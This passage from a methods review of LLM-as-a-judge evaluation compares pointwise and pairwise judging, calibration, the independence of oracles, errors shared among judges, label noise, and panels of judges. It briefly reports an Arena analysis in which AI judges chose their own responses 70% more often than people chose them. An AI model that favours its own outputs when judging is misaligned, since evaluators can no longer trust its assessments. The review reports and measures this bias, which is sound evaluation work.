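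However, the descriptions are not fully consistent. The later study reports that the judge ran at temperature zero, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan say was unavailable for GPT-5 when they collected their labels. Their own judge, GPT-4.1 nano, did run at temperature zero, so the main pointwise scores may have come from that model. In a separate test in the later study, its correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main results, but its recovery was only 2%.

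If GPT-4.1 nano did produce the pointwise scores, the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% is between a cheap model's scores and GPT-5's pairwise verdicts, with both measured against GPT-5's own labels. Some of the improvement would then come from the change of model. GPT-5.2's high recovery in the table could also be partly because it is related to GPT-5, which produced the labels.

A smaller test avoids the possible change of judge by using the same model and prompts for both formats. For each prompt, the judge either scored four responses separately or compared all six pairs. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. Over 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, but the results don't support a general advantage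 for side-by-side judging.

The labels probably don't fully explain the low within-prompt agreement. On 512 mathematics prompts, with answer correctness as the oracle, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. In a pilot closer to everyday use, with four responses from one system for each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%.

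### Turning score gaps into win rates

An evaluator who already has pointwise scores can compare responses without calling the judge again. The *induced margin* is A's score minus B's on the same prompt. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes estimating a win rate from this margin and argues that LLM judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring their quality.

Sood reanalysed a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, with its original judge and oracle. The judge gave a score of exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of 480 labelled responses from one system. The correlation between judge scores and labels was 0.39. Sood then compared every pair of responses with different labels, 111,400 pairs in all. When the two judge scores differed, the oracle preferred the response with the higher score 73.6% of the time.

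That percentage contains much the same information as a correlation of 0.39, although it looks better. If two normally distributed quantities have correlation r, the chance that they order a random pair the same way is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, or about 63% when r is 0.39. Sood's figure is 64.1% if ties count as half right. The pairs also consist of one system's responses to different prompts, so they mostly test whether the judge can tell which prompt the system answered better, and do not test whether it can compare two systems on one prompt.

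The sample contains only 49 comparisons on the same prompt, and 23 of them ended in ties. The judge was right on 22 of the other 26, but 18 of those 22 involved the deliberately unhelpful system, on which it made no errors. It was right on four of the six comparisons involving the system with a modified prompt and on neither of the two involving the rerun of the same system. These last eight comparisons are too few to estimate accuracy, and they provide no evidence that the judge can separate systems of similar quality.

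Sood's estimator is useful even if this evidence for it is weak. Let Y be 1 when the oracle prefers A's response, 0 when it prefers B's, and ½ when it considers them equal. The true win rate is the average of Y over all prompts. The evaluator labels some prompts and uses them to learn m(z), the average value of Y when the judge's margin is z. The estimated win rate over n new prompts is

(1/n) × [m(z₁) + m(z₂) + … + m(zₙ)].

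If m is correct for the prompts and systems in the comparison, its average equals the oracle win rate. One simple choice is

m(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)),

where β controls how quickly a larger margin becomes a more confident prediction. This form makes A's and B's estimated win rates add up to 100%.

In Sood's data, the fitted β was 4.26, which turns a margin of 0.10 into a 60.5% chance that A wins. Suppose A leads by 0.10 on 25 prompts, B leads by 0.10 on 15, and they tie on 60. A wins 62.5% of the comparisons that don't tie, but its calibrated win rate is only 51%. This β came from responses to different prompts, so a real comparison would need labels for both systems on the same prompts.

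The formula also gives A a 50% chance of being better whenever the judge's scores tie. If A is usually better on those prompts, the estimate of its win rate will be too low. A more flexible map could learn the rate for ties from labels. In either case, a win rate cannot show whether a system meets an absolute safety threshold.

### Inconsistent verdicts on close pairs

Pairwise judges often reverse their verdicts, but this may do little harm to a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ|, where Δ is the gap in strength between the two competitors. If Δ is 0.1, the stronger one wins 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is unsurprising. If Δ is 3, it wins 95.3% of the time, and a reversal is much stronger evidence of a mistake.

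A wrong verdict takes one win from the system that should have won, however far apart the two are in quality. Random errors between closely matched systems go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. When one system is much stronger, though, errors always take wins from it, which pulls the two closer together in the ranking.

Brocai and Becker tested six fairly small judges on 200 school reading texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict when the order was reversed for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict for only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4 nano kept its verdict for 78% of pairs, but its correlation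 was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and data set, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. An overall consistency rate is a poor way to choose a judge because it mixes distant and close pairs.

The same pattern explains most apparent failures of transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it reversed when the responses were swapped, and found no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In most violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but there was a clear winner between A and C. This can happen without contradiction if the first two gaps in quality are too small for the judge to detect and the third is large enough.

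Their argument works best for ranking many items of widely varying quality. A user choosing between two leading models, or among four responses from the same model, is mostly comparing responses of similar quality. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that such close pairs matter more for leaderboards of similar models. Errors on close pairs also may not cancel out, for instance if the judge picks the longer response whenever it would otherwise rate the two about equally.

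### When comparison adds bias

Superficial differences can influence a judge more when it sees both responses. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that pairwise judging strengthened preferences for longer answers and an authoritative tone, while pointwise judging was less susceptible. A pointwise judge can still reward length, but it has no shorter response to compare with the one it is scoring.

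Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR, a method that adds separate reasoning about each response to a pairwise judgment. It improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and outperformed pointwise judging on MT-Bench. These results suggest that an evaluator can keep some benefits of comparison while reducing its biases, though the tests used judges available in 2024.

### When recalibration is enough

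Pairwise judging can also appear better because its scores fall in a more useful place on the scale, rather than because it orders responses better. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) separated the two effects using submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 232 papers and had it either rate each paper from 1 to 10 or compare papers in pairs. They then computed Elo ratings from the comparisons.

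The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human reviewers' average scores were 0.422 for direct ratings and 0.410 for Elo. But 97% of the direct ratings fell between 6 and 8, so a cutoff of 6 identified only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below it. Elo identified 66.4%, partly because the analysis rescaled the Elo ratings to span the full range from 1 to 10 but did not rescale the direct ratings.

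To remove the effect of placement, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cutoff, chosen so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They did this for all 11,513 scored submissions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for direct ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112 and overtook Elo's, which was 0.079. Direct ratings also needed only 24% as many calls as Elo.

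Direct ratings still did better than Elo when both methods used the same number of calls. On the 232 papers, averaging five ratings per paper gave a rank correlation of 0.482 and a kappa of 0.296, compared with 0.410 and 0.225 for Elo. Huang and Zhou's Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so a better method of computing the ratings might narrow the gap.

Changing the cutoff cannot separate papers with the same score. In the original run, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct rating, so a top 20 could not be picked from the scores alone. Even after recalibration, none of the methods matched the human-score rule more often than rejecting every paper would have (59.5% of the time).

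## What makes a source of ground truth independent

An accuracy figure for a judge compares its scores with some other set of labels, so mistakes in those labels can hide the judge's own. Landesberg's test of side-by-side judging may have this weakness, because the judge and the oracle were possibly the same model. Labels can support a calibration claim if they meet four conditions:

1. Their errors do not share causes with the judge's errors.
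2. Nobody used them to choose or tune the judge.
3. They come from a sample of the systems and prompts that the claim covers, and the evaluator knows each response's probability of selection.
4. The evaluator has measured their noise.

Imperfect labels can still be used to calibrate a judge, such as those from a tired expert who marks some answers too high and others too low. Even perfectly consistent labels can't be used for this if their source shares the judge's preferences.

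### Errors that the oracle and the judge share

As before, T is a system's true quality and e is the judge's average error on that system. Write c for the oracle's average error. A validation study measures the difference between the two averages:

(T + e) − (T + c) = e − c.

If the judge and the oracle overrate a style by the same amount, e equals c and the study finds no error, even though both averages are too high by c. More labels from the same oracle won't reveal the error, because the formula doesn't contain T.

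If c differs between systems, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the judge and the oracle both score any response with bullet points 10 points too high.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 66 |
| Responses with bullet points | 20% | 80% |
| Shared error | +2 | +8 |
| Oracle's average | 72 | 74 |
| Judge's average | 72 | 74 |
| Measured judge error | 0 | 0 |

A is 4 points better than B, but both the judge and the oracle score B 2 points higher. A calibration map fitted to the oracle's labels would leave the average scores unchanged.

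Shared mistakes also inflate agreement on right-or-wrong verdicts. If a judge and a set of labels are each correct on 90% of responses and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on all responses. Replacing independent labels with labels that share the judge's mistakes therefore raises measured agreement by 18 percentage points, even though the judge is no more accurate.

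Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how much different judges' mistakes overlap (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). They gave 5,003 grading decisions from seven public benchmarks to three LLM judges from different companies and to two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. When one decision model, Jev, was confident and disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

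On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. Label errors may explain some of this gap, since a wrong label makes every correct judge appear to make the same mistake. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings than the human raters did on six of the seven sets, which fits that explanation.

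Human raters probably share fewer errors with LLM judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 open-weight LLM judges on the SummEval summaries. It measured how far ratings strayed from what a statistical model predicted, given each rater's severity and each summary's quality. The cases where human ratings strayed most were mostly not the ones where LLM ratings did (rank correlation 0.09). LLM ratings often strayed on a summary's consistency with its source, while human ratings strayed more often on coherence. This measure mainly captures disagreement within each group, so it would miss a mistake that every rater made.

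People and LLMs struggle with some of the same material. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research integrity norms, human annotators agreed least with one another on prompts with a "covert" framing, and LLM judges also agreed least with the humans on those prompts.

Human labels also lose much of their independence if the raters see the judge's verdict first. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four annotators rated how appropriate GPT-5 mini's judgments were, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.82. A rater who sees a plausible verdict first may accept it without noticing an error. It is better to have raters score the response before they see any verdict.

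### Tuning and sampling

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 judge prompts on the same 100 labelled responses and keeps the most accurate. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 87% on average. The extra seven points are luck and will disappear on new responses. Prompts for the same judge usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the evaluator still needs fresh labels to report the winner's accuracy.

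Automating the tuning of a judge makes overfitting easier. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent starting from a blank prompt built a judge of other agents' work. The agent reached about 70% of a human expert's quality in 5% of the time. An agent can run many more rounds of tuning than a person, and each round on the same labels makes them less informative about new cases. Rao and Callison-Burch avoided the problem by fixing the wording of every criterion in advance.

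An evaluator can correct for unequal sampling if they know each response's probability of being labeled. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses, and an evaluator labels all 100 that scored low and a random tenth of the other 900. If 40 of the 100 low-scoring responses and 81 of the 90 others are correct, the raw labels give an accuracy of 121/190, or 64%. But each label from the second group represents ten responses, so the correct estimate is (40 + 81 × 10)/1,000 = 85%. Landesberg and Narayan use the same kind of weighting when an evaluator deliberately labels more of the uncertain cases.

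The annotators in *What Users Leave Unsaid* annotated 250 responses, 50 from each fifth of the judge's scale. This design covers rare scores well, but it also spreads the scores more evenly than is usual in practice, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. The correlation of 0.82 may therefore be higher than it would be on an ordinary batch of responses.

Weighting cannot correct a sample whose selection probabilities are unknown, such as responses that users complained about. It also cannot account for responses that had no chance of being selected, so labels for one system cannot by themselves validate a claim about another.

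### Noise in the labels

If a label is as likely to be too high as too low, its errors cancel over many responses. They still make the estimate less precise. To estimate a judge's average error to within ±m at the 95% level, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × (v + τ²) / m²

labelled responses. Here v is the variance of the residuals that perfect labels would give, and τ² is the variance of the label noise. If both are 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and m is 0.03, the evaluator needs 342 labels instead of the 171 that would suffice without noise.

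A second rating of each response halves the noise variance and reduces the number of responses to 256, but that takes 512 ratings. Rating new responses once each is therefore more efficient for estimating an average. The evaluator still needs two or more ratings of some responses to estimate τ².

Random mistakes in right-or-wrong labels don't cancel in the same way. If a rater flips 10% of labels at random, a system that is 90% accurate appears to be 82% accurate, because there are more correct answers to mislabel than incorrect ones. This rater has a Youden's J of 0.8, so differences between systems shrink to 80% of their true size and take about 1.6 times as many labels to detect.

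A systematic error doesn't shrink as you add labels. If raters are 0.05 too generous and individual labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval from 100 labels is about ±0.06 and will often contain the true value. With 10,000 labels, the interval is about ±0.006 and will almost certainly miss it.

A rounding rule can create a systematic error. For a set of essays by English learners, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the human ratings and rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. Since 46.8% of the averages fell halfway between two levels, this raised the mean label by about 0.23 of a level. A judge that reproduced the raters' unrounded average would have looked slightly too strict.

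Measuring the noise in human ratings also shows how closely a judge could agree with them. Contreras repeatedly split the human ratings of each model into two halves, compared them, and found reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Even a perfect measure can correlate with noisy ratings only up to the square root of their reliability, which here is between 0.55 and 0.78. For the least reliable trait, a correlation of 0.5 could therefore be close to the maximum.

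Another common benchmark is agreement between people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts on three criteria. On one of them, whether a model had merely memorised a law, the kappa between the judge and the experts' combined label was 0.77, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This supports using the judge where an expert would otherwise work. But the judge and the experts could still share an error, and kappa alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge tends to be more lenient than the experts when they disagree.

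### When several ratings are defensible

Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. A comment might be toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another. Most studies have each rater pick one answer (forced choice) and combine the picks into a single "gold" label. Raters can instead give a *response set*, marking every answer that could reasonably apply.

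Forced choices can hide large differences in opinion. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 60 call it acceptable. In one case, each rater considered only one answer reasonable. In another, 10 accepted only "toxic", 30 accepted only "acceptable", and 60 accepted both and split evenly when they had to choose. In the second case, 70 raters thought "toxic" was a reasonable answer. A moderator who removes anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine which sets of answers raters consider reasonable only if the task gives raters a specific option for each case in which they accept more than one answer.

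The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. For each common measure of agreement with people, the researchers picked the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical jobs: filtering out undesirable responses and estimating the share of responses with a given property. Judges picked using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets.

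In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices about toxicity, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the judges were compared with response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one standard measure, but using it added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

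Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the original data sets contained only forced choices. They varied the probability that a rater who had picked one answer would also have accepted the other. In one toxicity analysis, Mistral Small overtook Claude once this probability reached 30%. These two judges' answers implied probabilities of 44% and 32%, but the other judges' implied only 4% to 11%, so it is unclear whether human raters would reach 30%. The experiments show that using gold labels to select a judge can lead to the wrong choice, but they don't measure how often this happens.

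The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking both people and judges for response sets, which list every answer the rater finds acceptable. For each model output, the evaluator computes the share of people who accepted each answer, computes the same share over repeated calls to each judge, and picks the judge with the smallest mean squared difference from the human shares. With existing forced-choice data, about 100 outputs rated both ways were enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into single answers, and this worked almost as well. The method applies only to scales with a fixed set of options.

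### Comparing kinds of oracle

Which source of ground truth to use depends partly on the claim. For example, user votes can support a claim about what users prefer, but not one about whether medical advice is safe.

| Oracle | How it can share an LLM judge's errors | Other common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A language model wrote or checked it | Wrong answers in the key, valid answers missing from it |
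| Executable tests | A language model wrote them | Inputs and requirements that no test covers |
| Machine-checked proof | A language model translated the problem | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Expert ratings | Experts saw the judge's verdict, or reward the same style | Cost, disagreement, lack of time to check details |
| User votes | Users and the judge both like confident or polished answers | Self-selected voters who may not know the right answer |
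| Later outcomes | Rarely, unless a model records the outcome | Delay, missing cases, other causes |
| Stronger language model | Similar training data and methods | Unmeasured noise, changes of version |

Tests and answer keys are the easiest sources of ground truth to repeat. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematics problems, executable code and constraint-based puzzles among the tasks with deterministic checks that take little compute. Landesberg and Narayan used unit tests to find that GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs, a bias that another language model might have shared. But a program can pass its tests and still fail on an untested input or be impossible to maintain, so a claim about overall code quality needs further evidence.

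Machine-checked proofs come closest to removing judgment from the source of ground truth. The kernel of Lean, a proof-checking language, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the proof's length and tone can't affect the result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs.

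The translation is the weak point, because the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not the original question. If a translator drops a condition, a correct proof may answer an easier problem. An LLM judge related to the translator might misread the question in the same way, so someone needs to compare a sample of the formal statements with the originals. Proofs in ordinary language avoid translation but need a reader, and using a language model as the reader adds another LLM judge.

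The choice of human raters can change how well an LLM judge appears to perform. Cong and colleagues' main analysis pooled ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. Quality estimates from their seven larger LLM judges had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the pooled ratings and 0.69 with the experts' ratings alone. An evaluator with only the pooled ratings would have underestimated how well the judges matched the experts.

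*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably assess specialist material such as health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. It also found that an uncalibrated frontier model agreed much less with expert consensus, and that repeatedly changing the prompt did not close the gap.

Human raters can also reward the same surface features as an LLM judge does. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's data sets contained human ratings of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the labels, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that. On these data, a judge could therefore do as well as any other by recognising ChatGPT's style, without checking facts, although ChatGPT's answers may have been better.

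User votes are cheap to collect in large numbers. Voters on Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but they may not know whether the answer is right. They also choose to take part, so the evaluator cannot tell how likely a typical customer was to be in the sample.

Later outcomes can expose errors that nobody could find by reading the response. Landesberg and Narayan compare judge scores with surrogate measures in medicine, which can improve while patients get worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. An AI tutor's explanations could likewise earn high judge scores but lower students' exam results. The exam results would reveal this, but only after a delay and only if the evaluator can separate the tutor's effect from differences between students. Outcomes are also often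 missing for users who gave up.

### Work that people struggle to check

Expert ratings become less useful as the work gets harder to assess. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work in science, strategy, law and medicine. This is a strong claim about four broad fields, and it probably holds much more for some tasks than for others.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* re-examined 30 runs by computer-use agents that human annotators had labelled successful in an existing benchmark, AgentRewardBench. Under the paper's guidelines, 8 of the 30 had failed, so about 27% of the "success" labels were wrong. The paper calls this figure a false positive rate, but calculating that rate would also require the number of failed runs that the annotators had labelled correctly.

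Some of the eight may reflect stricter guidelines rather than mistakes, and 30 runs is a small sample. But if 27% of "success" labels were wrong and no "failure" labels were, an agent with a labelled success rate of 60% would actually succeed 44% of the time. The labelling mistakes also may not be independent of the judge's, because an agent's confident final report could mislead both the labeller and the judge.

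Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving reviewers smaller things to check. A reviewer who cannot assess a whole run may be able to confirm that a booking exists or that a file contains the right total. This makes individual labels more reliable, but the claim then covers only the parts that reviewers checked.

### A language model as the oracle

When the oracle is a language model, a study can show only that one model's scores predict another's. This limit applies to Landesberg and Narayan's results because they used GPT-5 as the oracle. Their judge came from the same company, and GPT-5 scored each response only once at temperature 1.0, so they did not measure the noise in GPT-5's labels. The labelled responses did come from the systems and prompts under evaluation.

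A more capable oracle isn't necessarily independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran each company's more expensive model and found that it repeated the decision models' confident errors. Passing the decision models' uncertain verdicts to the more expensive models raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, even with cutoffs chosen using the correct labels.

Contreras provides an example of how such an oracle could mislead. People and LLM judges rated the 25 models' responses, and the models also answered questionnaires about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, a broad trait that includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Without the human ratings, a researcher might have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The difference between the two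 correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it came from a single test on 25 models with no correction for multiple comparisons.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a general limit on estimating calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, without true labels. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two possible worlds, and an LLM judge could return the same verdicts, but the confidence could be accurate in one world and badly wrong in the other because the true answers are different. A method that uses no true labels must return the same estimate in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is off by at least half the difference between the two calibration errors.

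This is a worst-case result. In practice, if a judge has been accurate on similar questions, one of the two worlds is much more plausible. But the evidence of that accuracy must come from true labels at some point.

A study can therefore use a language model to label many responses and have people or tests label a random sample of them. The sample has to include responses on which the judge and the model oracle agree. Reviewing only their disagreements takes less work but misses any error they share.

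## Whether other judges can confirm a ranking

Teams without labels often check a comparison by repeating it with a judge from another company. If both judges prefer system A, their agreement is good evidence that A is better only if the judges are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### A preregistered test

Han and Kim (2026) tested this check on Chatbot Arena data in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They used 4,000 "battles" (comparisons with one user's vote each) covering 33 pairs drawn from nine systems, and left out tied votes. Five judges compared the responses in both orders. If a judge picked a different system in each order, the result counted as a tie.

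Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting these verdicts, and disclosed two later changes. After seeing the results of the three Claude judges, they dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they had not opened an account with a service to host it. They also changed how majority votes handle ties and missing verdicts, which affected none of the hypotheses.

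They predicted that judges would often disagree with voters on single battles (median Cohen's kappa below 0.6) but would still rank the systems in nearly the same order (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
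| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

"Wrong" here means different from the voters' order. The median tau was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.72, so the prediction about rankings failed. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judges.

The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Votes record which answers users liked, not whether they were correct, so lower agreement doesn't make the larger models worse judges. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its low agreement.

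### What a second judge added

Voters preferred one system by a statistically significant margin in 23 of the 33 pairs. Han and Kim checked whether the three cheaper judges, each from a different company, also showed a significant preference on these pairs and whether it matched the voters' preference.

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Conclusions matching voters |
|---|---|---|
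| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, a statistically significant improvement. But all of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because they were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one.

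A team already using Haiku would have done worse by requiring Luna to confirm Haiku's conclusions. Only 35% of the comparisons would still have had a conclusion. The team would have lost 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one, an error all three judges made. The share of conclusions that were correct would have fallen from 96% to 88%.

A team without labels cannot tell whether its second judge is more like Flash-Lite or Luna. Disagreement between the two judges is a sign that at least one is unreliable, but it doesn't identify which one.

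Judges from different companies can still share preferences. Compared with voters, Haiku and Flash-Lite both scored Google's and OpenAI's systems 10 to 16 percentage points higher and Anthropic's 10 to 11 points lower. Some of this may reflect consistency rather than bias, because voters also ranked the Google and OpenAI systems above the Anthropic ones, and a judge more consistent than individual voters will widen such gaps.

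Consistency is less likely to explain other differences. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges both ranked it fourth. All five judges also scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than voters did, so any two of these judges could agree in ranking those systems too low.

### Agreement on single items and on whole systems

An earlier benchmark, JuStRank (Gera et al., 2025), assessed 48 judge configurations by how well their system rankings matched a leaderboard based on human judgments. According to Han and Kim, it showed that how well a judge does on single verdicts can differ from how well it ranks systems. Many researchers took this kind of result to mean that judges can rank systems well even when their single verdicts are poor.

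This can happen when a judge's mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of battles, and a judge reverses 35% of these preferences regardless of which system wrote which response. A's expected win rate under the judge is

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53.

The judge is wrong on more than a third of the battles, but with 1,000 battles it still puts A ahead about 97% of the time. With 121 battles, the average per pair in Han and Kim's study, it does so about 75% of the time.

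Some of the rank correlations could therefore be low by chance. Han and Kim simulated judges that made random mistakes at the observed rates, and every judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The systems were also fairly close in quality, since voters had no significant preference in 10 of the 33 pairs. JuStRank's optimistic result and Han and Kim's pessimistic one may each be right for the systems it covered.

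If a judge's mistakes favour particular systems, more verdicts will not correct the ranking. Han and Kim drew repeated samples from each pair's battles and recorded how many of a judge's verdicts were needed to reproduce the voters' preference in 95% of samples. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes were noisier and needed samples of 50 or 100 on eight pairs. Even with 100 verdicts, Sonnet, Opus and Luna fell short of 95% on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively. On those pairs, the judge's verdicts either favoured the system that voters did not prefer or barely favoured either one.

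### Why one vote per battle is not enough

The three cheaper judges all picked a winner in 2,351 battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have made unusual choices.

A simplified example shows why the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Suppose three judges always agree with one another and disagree with the voter in 20% of battles. Perhaps the judges always pick the response that most people would prefer, and one voter in five has a minority taste or clicks the wrong button. Or perhaps every vote reflects what most people would prefer, and the judges all make the same mistake in one battle in five. Both explanations predict the same verdicts and votes. Under either explanation, if the judges' disagreements with the voter were independent,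 all three would disagree with the voter in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of battles.

More votes on the same battle would help explain why the judges disagree with the voter. If ten other people read the two responses and eight side with the judges, the original voter was probably unusual. If eight side with the voter, the judges probably share an error. Collecting one vote on each of thousands of new battles doesn't show which explanation is right.

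Han and Kim think voter noise contributed substantially. The noise in single votes mostly averages out over all the votes on a pair of systems, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs. All three also disagreed with voters less often when voters had a stronger preference between the two systems. But these observations do not rule out shared errors on single battles, because errors that favour both systems equally would also average out.

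On 30 September 2026, Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, an analysis with a similar ambiguity. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. According to Han and Kim, the judges agreed with one another far more than with the voters. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Agreement among all twelve judges is therefore weak evidence of what a particular user will prefer. It may be better evidence of what most users prefer, because people also disagree with each other, as the experts in Zheng and colleagues' study did. Some of the battles included a response by one of the judges, and Arena found that judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them.

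### Counting effective votes

The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

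n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 effective votes. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so a panel with this correlation can't provide more than two, however many judges it has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. This makes the reference much less noisy than one person's label, although some items were ambiguous enough to divide the people who labeled them.

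The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel provided

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

Five judges would provide about 1.95 effective votes, and an unlimited number about 2.6. Ambiguity explains only part of the shortfall. On 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with fixed correct answers, it provided 1.99.

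The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the main items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 94% predicted for independent judges.

| Data set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
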